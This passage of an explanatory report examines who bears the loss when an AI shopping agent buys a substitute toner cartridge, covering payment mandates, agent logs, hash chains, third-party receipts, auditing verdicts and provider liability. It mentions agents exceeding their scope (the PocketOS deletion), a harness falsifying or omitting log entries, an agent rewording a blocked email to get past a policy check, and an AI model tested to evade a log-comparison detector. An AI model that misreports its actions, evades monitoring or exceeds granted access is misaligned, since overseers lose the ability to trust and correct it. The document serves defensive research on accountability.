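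After these checks, the bank can use the mandates as evidence of what the user and the other parties saw. The manager saw a category and a limit, so the bank has strong proof of a point nobody disputed, that the manager allowed up to $500 of office supplies.

Now suppose the open checkout mandate had also listed the firm's regular supplier as the only permitted merchant. The order would fail the first check because the new merchant is not on the list. The merchant should have checked this itself and returned a receipt with an error instead of shipping the cartridge. If it shipped anyway, it could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent had authority. The manager could get the same protection by listing the usual cartridge as the only acceptable item. But AP2 identifies items by a code, often the seller's own stock code, so a list written for one shop may not match the identical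 cartridge at another.

The two mandates differ by a single line, and on this view that line decides the case. A serious problem for the view is that the manager might not have thought to include it.

Even the first mandate is harder to write than it looks, because version 0.2 lets checkout mandates limit merchants and specific items but defines no limit for product categories. Someone would have to define "office supplies" as an extension, with an exact method for deciding whether a product belongs. A merchant whose software did not recognize the extension would have to treat that limit as failed. The merchant could then ask the manager to approve the exact order. If the new merchant's software had been out of date, the manager might therefore have seen the $260 cartridge after all.

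Even a strict list of merchants and items would not prevent the delivery fee, because AP2 defines no limit on delivery speed. If the regular supplier had stocked the usual cartridge, the agent could have added $45 for overnight delivery and paid $225, well under $500. A cap of $200 would have stopped this, but the five dispute checks, read literally, would not catch a breach of the cap. The fourth check refers to the processor's rules, which only require that the payment belong to the order. The rule on comparing a payment with its limits applies to the credential provider and the card network, which should have refused the payment at the time. A bank that later wants to know whether they were right to accept it has to repeat their check as well as the five dispute checks.

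The parties also have to read the numbers in the same way. AP2 defines the maximum in a price range as a whole number of cents, but the example next to the definition uses 100.50. A program that followed the definition and one that followed the example could interpret the manager's limit as amounts that differ by a factor of 100. Mistakes like this are easy to fix in a young specification, but until someone fixes them, comparing the two documents requires some judgment.

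### What AP2 leaves out

The result of the checks does not settle who pays the $305. AP2 places the use of mandates in dispute resolution outside its scope, so the rule has to come from a card network, a contract or a court. A network's rule may differ from what supporters of mandates expect. Visa's rule on registered providers, for instance, holds the cardholder responsible even when the agent breaks the cardholder's criteria. Under that rule, the firm would have to pay even if a failed check proved that the agent had broken its criteria.

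One attempt to fill this gap is *ADRP* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. It would add a dispute procedure on top of AP2, including a collection of earlier rulings. The proposal starts from the observation that once there is proof of what an agent did, disputes shift to whether those actions satisfied the mandate.

AP2 also sets no period for keeping mandates and receipts. According to its documentation, the parties would need to store the original encoded files, with any details the agent revealed, because even a reformatted copy can produce a different hash. A merchant can delete those files after 30 days and still comply with AP2, but a consumer may have 60 days from the card statement to complain, so the merchant's copy could be gone before the consumer complains.

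Retrieving the full record is awkward because AP2 protects privacy by giving the checkout mandate to the merchant and the payment mandate to the payment companies. The firm's bank might hold proof that the manager allowed spending up to $500 but no record of which merchants the manager had approved. The bank has to ask the merchant or the agent for that record, and AP2 defines no automatic way to do so, although its documentation notes that one would be very useful. The bank could use the shared hash as a reference number for its request, but a merchant that expects to lose the dispute has little reason to answer quickly.

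Delegation from one agent to another is outside the scope too. Suppose the toner agent hands the search to a specialist agent run by another company. The open mandate names the first agent's key, so the specialist cannot sign for the purchase. The first agent could sign for whatever the specialist finds, but then the record would not show who chose the cartridge.

AP2 covers only payments, although its designers suggest that others could use the same approach more widely. In the PocketOS case, the hosting company could have required a signed mandate before deleting anything. If the mandate had allowed only changes to web domains, which was all Crane had created the token for, a simple comparison would have shown that it didn't cover the deletion command. Someone would first have to define mandates for hosting commands, and the host would have to refuse commands without one.

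### Using one approval twice

A mandate proves that the user approved an order, but not necessarily that the user approved a second one. Suppose the agent orders the cartridge for $305, loses its connection before the confirmation arrives, and orders it again from another shop. Each order is under $500, each shop receives a valid mandate, and the firm has spent $610.

AP2 forbids a shopping agent that has presented an open mandate from presenting it again until it receives a receipt rejecting the first attempt. But this duty falls on the shopping agent, which the protocol otherwise treats as a potential attacker. To address this, AP2 suggests that ordinary code, rather than the language model, should control the agent's key and refuse to sign twice, and it requires that the model be unable to tamper with the receipts. That would work if the provider built it properly, but it is still the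 provider's software on the agent's side of the transaction, and the other parties can't see whether it is there. The credential provider, the network and the processor may reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 does not require them to.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026), Lan, Kaul and other engineers at eBay tested a way to move the check to the receiving end. They routed every request between agents and merchants through a separate program. The program first checks the mandate's signature and age. It then computes a hash from the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted action, and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate, so that nobody can use a mandate meant for one merchant at another. Finally, it records a one-time number from the mandate and rejects any later request with the same number. It checks and records the number in a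 single step, so two simultaneous requests with the same number cannot both get through.

In simulations with a mock merchant, this program stopped every attack the engineers tried, while a baseline program stopped none. It also produced no false alarms in the part of the evaluation that has a reported sample size (5,000). The added protection required little time or memory. At 10,000 transactions a second, each check took about 3.8 milliseconds on average. In a breakdown of the processing time, about 2.5 milliseconds of the total was for verifying signatures, which any system has to do. The list of used numbers peaked at about 12 megabytes.

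The scores of 100 and zero percent are less dramatic than they look. As Lan and colleagues more or less acknowledge, the perfect score follows from the design, since the program is built to reject repeated numbers. The baseline checked only the signature and the expiry time, but version 0.2 also requires the merchant to check the order's hash and the user's limits, which should stop at least some of the attacks that got past the baseline. A more informative test removed one safeguard at a time. The one-time number alone stopped repeats at the same shop but not mandates redirected to another shop, and the hash alone did the reverse, so a system needs both.

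The method might not prevent the firm's duplicate toner order. The engineers kept each number for about a minute, which suits a closed mandate that the agent signs just before paying. An open mandate might be valid for a week while the agent waits for the usual cartridge to come back into stock, and the program would have to store its number for that long. The two shops would also have to share one list of used numbers, because if each ran its own program, the second shop would have no record that the mandate had been used at the first. The method also cannot help when someone tricks a legitimate agent into obtaining a valid mandate for the wrong purchase, which the paper leaves as an open problem.

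*Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter design from ChainIT, where all five authors are executives. Before a payment goes ahead, the system computes a hash of the exact transaction, including the payer, the payee, the amount, the fees and the payment method. It also reserves the money against the limit. For the toner order, it would set aside $305 of the $500, leaving $195, so a second $305 order would fail even if it arrived at the same moment. The system then issues a credential for that one transaction, which the payment system uses up as the payment goes through. If the price changes, the hash changes too, and the credential no longer works.

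This design would probably have prevented the toner dispute. In one of the paper's examples, an agent reaches the limit of its authority when it tries to pay a new payee, and a person must then approve the exact transaction with a biometric check. The manager would therefore have seen the new shop before the agent paid it. The protection depends on the payment going through ChainIT's platform or a partner that enforces the same rules, so an agent that also has the firm's card number could bypass it. The paper is also a company's account of its own product, so it is weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

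### Verifiable Intent, FIDO and EMVCo

In March 2026 Mastercard introduced Verifiable Intent, which is meant to create a tamper-resistant record of what the user authorized that consumers, merchants and issuing banks can all rely on. Mastercard developed it with Google, aligned it with AP2, and planned to build it into Agent Pay, its service for payments by agents.

The limits in Verifiable Intent are much like AP2's. A draft on the IETF website lists permitted merchants and items as limits on the checkout, and permitted payees among the limits on the payment. The specification treats details such as a product's name, brand, color and size as information, not as limits for software to enforce. So the manager could write "original brand" into the record, and the software still wouldn't block the purchase of the compatible cartridge. A bank or judge could later read those words as evidence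 of what the manager had asked for.

Both schemes are now with the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops standards for secure login. According to PYMNTS's *Google and Mastercard Contribute Agentic Commerce Standards to FIDO Alliance*, Google donated AP2, Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, and FIDO's payments working group will use them to develop specifications for purchases that agents initiate. Merchants would much rather support one format than two. Because the group will first review and develop both contributions, the mandate merchants receive in a few years may not look like the one above.

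A single mandate works badly for permissions that last over time, such as recurring purchases and running budgets. EMVCo, the technical standards body for card payments, addresses these permissions in a draft framework released on September 1 for public comment until the end of that month (EMVCo, 2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of an agent with $300 a month for groceries. Three purchases fit the budget and a fourth exceeds it, although the card is valid and the last merchant did nothing wrong.

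The toner firm's limit raises the same difficulty. The manager may have meant $500 per order or $500 a month. If the limit was monthly and the agent had already bought $230 of paper, the toner would bring the total to $535. The new merchant could not tell from an order for one cartridge that this was over the limit. AP2 defines a budget limit for repeated purchases, but someone has to keep a running total of what the agent has spent under the mandate.

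EMVCo proposes a shared set of "Intent Services", where the companies involved in a payment could register what the user authorized, update it, and look it up before, during or after a purchase. These services would complement signed records such as Verifiable Intent. They could also fill AP2's gap on retrieval, since a bank handling a chargeback would know where to find what the user authorized. But the draft is a framework for possible specifications, and no bank has to follow it yet. Clinton Allen, who chairs the task force behind it, warns in an article for EMVCo that the number of competing standards and protocols could fragment the market.

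### Approving the exact purchase

A user can avoid the difficulty of writing good limits by approving each purchase. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI announced on November 13 in *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), works this way. It lets OpenAI's agents pay without access to the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. It was first available to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, through the personal agents that OpenAI calls Dots. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items, sees the total, chooses a card and approves with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan.

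This resembles AP2's procedure for a user who is present. In the toner case, the manager would have seen a compatible cartridge and a total of $305 instead of the usual $180. If the manager had approved, the agent would have had express authority, and a refusal would have ended the matter without a charge.

Some disputes would remain. A manager who approves thirty routine orders a week will probably stop reading them carefully, and may honestly not remember agreeing to overnight delivery. That is a weak reason to refuse to pay, as it is for someone who signs a contract without reading it. The manager would have a far stronger complaint if the order placed differed from the one shown on the screen. To answer it, the provider would need a record that ties the fingerprint scan to the exact order, which the hash in an AP2 mandate is meant to provide.

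Approving every cartridge also makes an agent much less convenient, and Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants its agents to have more control over purchases. Once the manager stops approving each order, the firm will need limits again, and the agent will probably draft them.

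## The view that records the agent did not write should decide

A mandate can establish what the user allowed, but resolving a dispute also requires knowing what the agent did. Often the only detailed account is the log that the agent's own software keeps. Several researchers argue that this log should carry little weight and that records from systems outside the agent's control should decide the dispute.

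Suppose the provider answers the manager's complaint with a log entry from 2:03 p.m. that reads "User confirmed substitute cartridge." The manager remembers no such question. The provider points out that the entry carries a valid digital signature. The signature proves that nobody has changed the entry since the software signed it, but not that the manager confirmed anything, because the software would have signed a false entry in the same way. The log may also be incomplete. If the manager wrote "no, wait" at 2:04 and the software never logged the message, the signatures on the other entries would still be valid.

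Many firms do not let the employee who makes a payment also approve it, and they keep the approval where that employee cannot edit it. An agent that logs its own approvals does both jobs, so its log resembles testimony from a witness with a stake in the case. The stake belongs to the agent's provider, which built the software and may owe the firm $305.

### What an agent's own log can leave out

The best measurements come from coding agents. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied the *harness*, the code that connects a language model to its tools and records each run. None of the sixteen agent frameworks it examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

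They then gave one coding agent, aider, a *hash chain*, in which every log entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain. In 28 runs they made the harness falsify the record as it wrote it. In 14 of these it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had not produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

Logs also have gaps when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, another coding agent, accepts one action at a time. If the model proposes several at once, the harness rejects the reply, asks for a single action, and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs of the unmodified software, 19 records had gaps of this kind but contained nothing false. A shopping agent with the same flaw could propose orders at three shops at once, have them rejected, and leave a log that shows only the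 single purchase it made next.

Careful reading doesn't make up for this. Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 records and asked AI models and human volunteers which records someone had changed. One model caught 49 percent of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5 percent of the clean ones. Another caught 85 percent but wrongly flagged 42 percent of the clean ones. The volunteers, voting in groups of three, caught 37 percent. The researchers chose alterations that were hard to spot, so a clumsy forgery would be easier to catch. Still, a bank employee working through a queue of chargebacks is unlikely to do better.

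### How to state a claim that records can settle

If the agent's log is not enough, the parties need to know which other records would be. Zhao and colleagues (2026) address this in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which borrows from accounting. Before accepting a job, an auditor asks whether there is a suitable standard to check against and whether the evidence is obtainable. The paper calls a claim about an agent *auditable* when it specifies four things:

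- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

"Our agent is safe" specifies none of these, so no record could settle it.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action complied with a policy. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish that even one action broke the policy. It is *supported* only if there is evidence that the records captured every relevant action and that each one complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

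The idea of an undecidable verdict comes from *Auditable Agents*, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). They prove that leaving one required field out of a log can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, a log that lists every purchase but not the vendor can't show whether the agent bought only from approved vendors.

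The toner firm could claim, for example, that "every order the agent placed in November with a new merchant had prior approval for that merchant and amount." The $305 order would contradict this if the approval records were complete and contained no such approval. But the firm had no such policy, only the instruction to buy "the usual toner", and Zhao and colleagues say their method cannot decide rules that depend on meaning. The method would be more useful for settling particular facts, such as whether the agent asked the manager about the substitute.

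### One claim about email, with five sets of evidence

Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that summarizes documents and emails them. They made up the records for teaching and ran no agent, so the example does not test the method.

The firm in the example states that a person approves every external email. The researchers narrow this to a claim about the agent's external emails with attachments sent in March 2026. Each email must comply with version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a *grant*, a permission that an authorization server issues and logs. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email, and the grant must specify the recipient and the attachment's hash. The auditor can ask for the agent's log, the server's log of grants, and the delivery log of the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass through.

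In State A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration. It includes an approval step and lets the agent email any address, although the task involves only one outside lawyer. From this, the auditor can tell what the agent could have done in March but can't decide the claim about what it did.

In State B, the records of one email match across all three logs. The agent's log includes a grant for it. The server logged that a person approved that grant at 10:02:11, for the same recipient and attachment. The gateway logged the delivery four seconds later and computed a matching hash. This email complied with P-7, but the claim covers the whole month, so the auditor still has to match every other delivery to a grant.

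State C is about an email to a press address. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window but doesn't identify a grant. The gateway delivered the email, but the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, contains no grant covering it. That one email is enough to contradict the claim, which covers all of March.

In State D, the agent's log again shows no grant, but the server's log for that hour disappeared when the firm moved its storage. There may never have been a grant, or it may have been in the lost log. The verdict on this email is undecidable, so an auditor would be wrong to report a violation. The firm's failure to keep the log is a separate finding.

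In State E, the agent's log has a hash chain and valid signatures and lists three emails, but the gateway delivered four from the agent's account. The log may have dropped an entry, the agent may have sent the fourth email by a route it does not log, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict on the fourth email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

### Why a click in the chat window is not a grant

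State C depends on the difference between a confirmation and a grant. A confirmation is a click on "approve" in the agent's chat window, where the agent's software draws the button, receives the click and writes the log entry. Even if the user really did click, a bug could attach the click to the wrong question, or the window could display one recipient while the agent emails another. For a grant, the user signs in to a separate server, which records the approval and issues a token for it. The agent can present the token, but it can't write to the server's log. A P-7 grant also names the recipient and the file, so the agent can't reuse a general "yes, send it" for a different document.

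*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), takes the same position. Its authors, who work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, write that confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The agent should have the authorization server confirm the request before it uses a protected resource, which the server might do by sending a notification to the user's phone. They concede that approvals in the middle of a task may need more design work. An IETF working group has since adopted the draft and, according to its status page, replaced it with its own version in September 2026. That version is still a work in progress, and nobody is legally required to follow it.

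The draft uses "authorization" in the technical sense of permission. Under agency law, if the manager did approve the $260 cartridge in the agent's window, the firm authorized the purchase, whatever the server's log contains. Zhao and colleagues accept that their verdict in State C does not show what the user intended or who is legally responsible. A strict rule that an order without a grant is unauthorized would let a manager approve a cartridge in the chat, find it cheaper the next day and disown the order. A better rule might treat the click as evidence but give it little weight when only the provider's own log shows that it happened.

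Sending every action to a server for approval may also lead people to stop reading the requests, which *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) calls "prompt fatigue." Zhao and colleagues would let one grant cover a batch of actions, which an auditor can still check. For example, the toner manager could approve a list of cartridges and sellers once a quarter.

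### Three conditions and the reasons for them

Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to prove that a claim that an agent always followed a policy requires three things the agent's own log cannot supply. The model assumes that the party under audit may leave actions out of its records but never invents them. It also assumes that independent record-keepers are always accurate and that the audited party can't alter their records.

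All the proofs use the same idea. In one possible version of March, the agent sent two emails, both with grants. In another, it also sent a third email without a grant and left it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only verdict that can't be wrong is "undecidable".

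If an agent could always have taken one more forbidden action without changing any independent record, no reliable rule can return "supported". That verdict requires evidence that rules out an unrecorded violation, such as the log of a gateway that every email must pass through. This condition is called *coverage*.

*Authorization* must be tied to the details of each action. Suppose the policy requires a person to approve each recipient, and only the agent's log records approvals. The records again can't distinguish an email that a person approved from one that nobody approved, because the agent's log could contain the same approval in both cases. The same problem arises if an independent server records that someone approved "an email" but doesn't record the recipient.

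An auditor must also check completeness separately from integrity. If the agent never logs an email, the signed entries stay the same, so all the signatures and hashes still verify. An outsider's copy of the latest hash doesn't expose the omission either, because that hash covers only what the agent submitted.

A manager can prove that an agent broke a rule with much less evidence than a provider needs to prove that its agent never does. One email is enough, if the agent certainly sent it and a complete log of grants contains no permission to send it.

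The proofs are convincing under their assumptions, but real record-keepers make mistakes, and Dai and colleagues showed how easily a harness can add something that never happened. The standard for "supported" is also very strict, because the claim has to hold in every history that fits the records. Civil courts generally ask what is more likely than not. A judge could therefore find that the manager probably approved the substitute, even if an auditor would have to call the question undecidable on the same evidence.

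### Hash chains and checkpoints

A hash chain is the easiest protection to add because only the provider has to do anything. Nian and colleagues report that checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, a delay too short for someone buying toner to notice. The chain exposes an edit to one old entry, but a provider that controls the whole log can hide the edit by recomputing every later hash.

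A *checkpoint* prevents this. The provider regularly sends the latest hash to someone outside its control, such as the customer, an auditor or a public timestamping service. If the provider later rewrites an earlier entry, the new chain will not match the hash the outsider holds. The outsider only has to store that hash, a short string of characters, and never has to see the log.

Suppose the toner provider had sent a checkpoint at 3 p.m. on the day of the order, and the manager complained the next morning. The provider could not then insert a 2:03 entry about the manager accepting substitutes without contradicting the checkpoint. The checkpoint helps protect against a provider that alters its log after a complaint, but not against an entry that was already false at 2:03 or a message the software never logged.

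### Receipts from the service that receives the request

The merchant already has its own record of the order, so it could sign that record, as merchants do under AP2. In *Notarized Agents*, the software developer Figuera (2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, with receipts for every kind of request an agent makes.

When an agent contacts a service, it presents a token that includes the owner's public encryption key. The service carries out or refuses the request and then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the request and the response. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key, and submits it to a public log that accepts additions but not changes. The owner can find the token's receipts, check their signatures and decrypt them. Neither the agent nor its provider can forge a receipt, because they don't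 have the service's signing key.

In the toner case, the merchant's receipt would prove that the agent ordered a compatible cartridge, which nobody disputes. A receipt from the firm's regular supplier could be more useful. If the provider claims the usual cartridge was out of stock, that receipt could confirm both the agent's request for it and the supplier's answer. Someone would still need a copy of the answer, since the receipt contains only a hash of it.

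In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28. Each signed receipt was 467 bytes, regardless of the size of the request. The tests used a simulated log, so the times don't include sending a receipt to a real one.

Getting services to cooperate is a much bigger obstacle than cost, because every service the agent uses would have to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero and says that services have no reason to take part. That could change if a law required receipts, or if payment companies settled only transactions that had them, but a small toner shop is unlikely to add them on its own.

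Even with wide adoption, an agent that avoids participating services would leave no receipts. The log's operator could also return ten valid receipts when twenty exist, and the owner could not tell. Sello therefore does not meet the coverage condition by itself. The merchant is independent of the agent, but it has a stake in the dispute because it wants to keep the $305. Its signature is good evidence of what it received only if it had no reason to misstate that. Figuera acknowledges that a service could issue false receipts, and suggests comparing receipts from several services involved in the same task.

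### A trusted layer that records each action

Another approach is to put a separate recording program between the agent and everything it can affect. This is easier to adopt because merchants don't have to cooperate, but whoever runs the recorder has to be trustworthy.

Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, argues that people are entitled to a complete, verifiable record of what AI agents do on their own computers. Zhang built a program called PunkGo to provide one. An agent submits each action to PunkGo, which checks whether the agent may take it, adds it to a log and returns a receipt. The user can set PunkGo to hold certain actions, such as a purchase from a new merchant, until a person approves them. The log then contains both the request and the person's response.

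On a desktop computer, PunkGo took a median of 0.7 to 1.3 milliseconds per action and handled about 400 actions a second, far more than one office needs. A proof that an entry was in a log of 10,000 was only 448 bytes, but creating it took about 19 milliseconds, and a test with 100,000 entries was impractical. The program also passed Zhang's own tests, which included editing a stored entry without going through the program to see whether it would detect the change.

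PunkGo has gaps that matter in a dispute. It records what the agent claims to have done without checking whether it happened, so an agent could report ordering the $180 cartridge and actually order the $260 one. PunkGo also leaves out actions that it rejects as out of bounds, which an investigator would often want to see. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, and the agent rewords it and tries again. If the record contains only the final email, nobody can tell whether the agent got around the policy.

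The person with full control of the computer can also rewrite PunkGo's log. Zhang designed it to protect users from their agents, and for that purpose it makes sense to trust the user. But in the toner dispute the user is a party, so the merchant and the provider could object that the firm's log is no more independent than the provider's. Regularly lodging checkpoints of the log with an outsider would answer much of that objection.

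The outside recorder that Dai and colleagues tested captures all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness starts, and every file it changes, without relying on what the agent submits. Software then compares this record with the harness's own log to find anything missing from the log or added to it. In the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before the runs began. The software found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no false additions in the 84 unaltered logs. It flagged missing entries in 15 of those unaltered logs, which were real gaps in SWE-agent's logging.

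The software did worse in an earlier test, where it found 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered logs until the researchers added exceptions to its rules. They also had an AI model study the rules and try to evade them. It succeeded by copying genuine sentences from elsewhere in the log, and the researchers then blocked this method with a one-line change. The outside record needed 1.08 times as much storage as the logs it was used to check, but the way the researchers stored it took 2.78 times as much.

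These are strong results for five coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, but nobody has shown that the method works as well for shopping. The toner provider would also normally run the recorder on its own servers, and the researchers assume that whoever runs it is honest. In one set of their runs, the company that supplied the model had kept its own copies of all 708 requests, and these matched the recorder's exactly. If the toner provider rents its model from another company, that company's copies could show whether the conversation contained a "yes" from the manager, without relying on the provider's recorder. They would show only what the provider's software passed on as the manager's words, so a record from the firm's own messaging system would be better.

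### Matching records across companies

Independent records are useful only if someone can tell that they concern the same task. The provider, the merchant and the bank may each have the toner job under a different number. If the firm's agents placed two similar orders that afternoon, an investigator could match the charge to the wrong instruction.

In several papers, AI governance researcher Alan Chan and colleagues have proposed identifiers for agents. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests attaching an identifier to an agent's actions to link each one to the agent, its user, its developer and the company that deployed it. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) argues for identifying each running instance of a system. A user account doesn't separate the activity of two agents working for the same customer. An instance identifier would help an investigator find the agent that a customer complained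 about, or show that someone had hijacked the agent.

According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), the access tokens commonly used today cannot link an agent's activity across companies or link a subagent to the agent that created it. A company that deals only with agents could require an identifier. A toner shop that also serves people would find this harder, because it would first have to work out which customers are agents.

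An identifier shows which agent acted, but not who sent it. Many agents now log in as the user, so the merchant can't tell the agent from the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends tokens that name both the user who delegated the task and the agent that carries it out. South and colleagues propose a fuller version. A login service issues a token that identifies the user, and a second token identifies the agent. The user then signs a *delegation token*, which refers to both and can include limits, an expiry time and an address for logging. If the firm had used a delegation token, the merchant could have checked that the agent was acting for the firm and that the delegation had not expired.

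Relying on records the agent did not write works less well when agents delegate to one another. *AI Identity* (2026) finds that no production-ready standard lets every service in a chain of agents trace the authorization back to the person who started the chain. A merchant may be able to identify only the last agent.

Luitel proposes a simpler way to match records, in which every company copies a random reference number for each task into its own records. The number would give the agent no authority and reveal no names. The manager could give it to the bank, which could then ask the provider and the merchant for every record with that number. All of them would have to agree to store it, and no law seems close to requiring that. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of what they do for users, but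 Luitel points out that it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology has proposed starting with agents that work inside a single organization and leaving those that work across companies for later.

### Privacy, storage and the AI Act

Better evidence usually means that more companies know more about the user. An identifier that links an agent's purchases for an investigator could also link them for an advertiser, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could use it to target particular users. Sello encrypts its receipts, but the public log still reveals which service signed each one. Anyone with the agent's token can find all its receipts, but not read them. Limits can be sensitive too. If the toner merchant could see in a delegation token that the agent may spend $500, it would have less reason to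 offer a discount.

Some of these problems have technical solutions. South and colleagues describe credentials that let a user disclose only the facts a merchant needs. Luitel proposes making the task number short-lived and visible only to the companies involved. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the whole token. But a record can also reveal too little. As Zhao and colleagues point out, the minimum log in the draft by Kasselman and colleagues includes the agent, the user, the resource and the action, but not details such as an email's recipient. A toner log that met this minimum might show a permitted purchase without showing which cartridge the agent bought.

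These designs depend on logs that nobody can erase, but European data protection law gives people a right to have personal data deleted in some circumstances. Zhang suggests encrypting the entries and destroying the key when someone asks for deletion. The hashes would still verify, but nobody could read the entries. PunkGo does not yet do this. Destroying the key would also destroy evidence, so a company would need a rule against deleting records while a dispute is open.

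The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a general duty to keep such logs. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, and Article 19 requires those logs to be kept for at least six months. These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that July postponed them. According to Zhao and colleagues, Article 12 now applies from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

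An agent that buys office supplies would probably not count as high-risk, so the toner firm could not rely on these duties even after 2027. Article 12 also doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim or who must write them. A provider could apparently comply with a log that its own agent writes, which is the kind of record that proponents of this view distrust.

For most agents, then, the independent record will often be missing, and a reviewer will have to call the dispute undecidable. An auditor can stop there and name the missing log, but a bank handling the toner chargeback still has to decide who bears the $305. Zhao and colleagues ask who should bear the uncertainty when a record lacks the evidence to settle a dispute, but they leave the question open for discussion.

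## The view that the agent's provider should bear the doubt

When nobody can prove what the user authorized, current rules usually leave the loss with the user or the merchant. The provider could bear the loss instead. The merchant would keep the payment if it had filled an ordinary order in good faith. The user would ask the provider for a refund, and the provider would have to pay unless it could show that the user had authorized the purchase.

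This rule is narrower than making the provider pay for everything its agent does. A provider that can produce a reliable record of the manager's "yes, get that one" owes nothing. The rule matters when the manager denies having been asked and nobody can prove whether they were.

The case for the rule starts with the provider's control over how the agent reads an instruction. When the manager typed a four-word instruction, the provider had already decided what the agent does when an item is out of stock, whether it may add a delivery fee, and how unsure it has to be before it asks. If those choices turn out badly, the provider can change them for every customer at once, while the manager can only write more detailed instructions.

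The provider also keeps the records. A manager who says "nobody asked me about a substitute" is trying to prove that something did not happen, without access to the system where it would have happened. The provider can save the request, the agent's question and the answer, and can give a copy to a third party. If the provider loses any dispute in which these records are missing, it has a strong reason to keep them. It has much less reason under Visa's rule, which makes the cardholder responsible for whatever a registered provider does.

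Losses are also easier to bear when many customers share them. Suppose one order in a thousand ends in a $305 dispute that nobody can settle. Refunding these customers would cost the provider about 30 cents per order, which it could add to its prices. Without refunds, each of these customers would lose the whole $305.

The argument is weaker when the records are complete and the parties disagree only about what a word means. The manager chose the word "usual", and courts often read an unclear contract term against whoever wrote it. But the agent had the last chance to clear up the doubt because, unlike the manager, it had information showing that the usual cartridge was out of stock.

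### Lee's "shadow principals"

It is hard to find a duty for the provider in agency law, which mainly covers a principal who gives instructions and an agent who carries them out. The provider fits neither role well. The legal scholar Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that the companies that design, build and market AI agents are their "shadow principals". These companies have a persistent and extensive influence on what an agent does, mostly out of the user's sight, even though the agent is supposed to be acting for the user. Their influence is incomplete because the user also gives instructions.

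The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a developer that uses hidden instructions and connections to other software to make a shopping agent favor stores that share revenue with it. As with the phonograph commission, a court could treat such an arrangement as a reason not to read "usual" generously, but that alone would not make the toner provider pay.

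According to The Regulatory Review's summary of Lee's argument, agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing on developers certain duties that would protect users and third parties. Lee would keep the doctrine but rework existing duties, such as the duty of loyalty, to account for shadow principals.

If the provider owed the firm a duty of loyalty, the firm could sue it directly over a hidden commission. The duty would be less useful if the agent had simply misread "the usual toner" as any cartridge that fits, because a mistake is not disloyal. Lee's argument is therefore a good reason to make providers answerable to users, but a weaker one for making them pay whenever the facts are unclear.

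Agency law may also offer a more direct way to hold the provider responsible. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) suggests that the customer could be the principal and the provider the agent. A company, unlike a program, can consent to that role and pay damages. The provider would presumably answer that it supplied software and never agreed to act on the customer's behalf, and it can write its terms of service to support that answer.

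It is not always clear which company is the provider. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "shadow principals" for developers, platforms and advertisers. *AI Agents are not ready* describes an agent's behavior as the joint product of model trainers, model hosts, application developers and users. In the PocketOS deletion, Cursor had built the coding agent and Anthropic had built the model it used. The simplest rule for users would be that the company they signed up with pays first and then recovers what it can from the others.

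Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act would bring American law closer to Lee's position. According to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, he wants agents to operate like fiduciaries, who owe a duty of loyalty. He also wants a federal registry of trusted agents.

### What American Express promises

On April 14, 2026, American Express announced Agent Purchase Protection, which it called an industry first. The company promised that it would "in the future" protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error.

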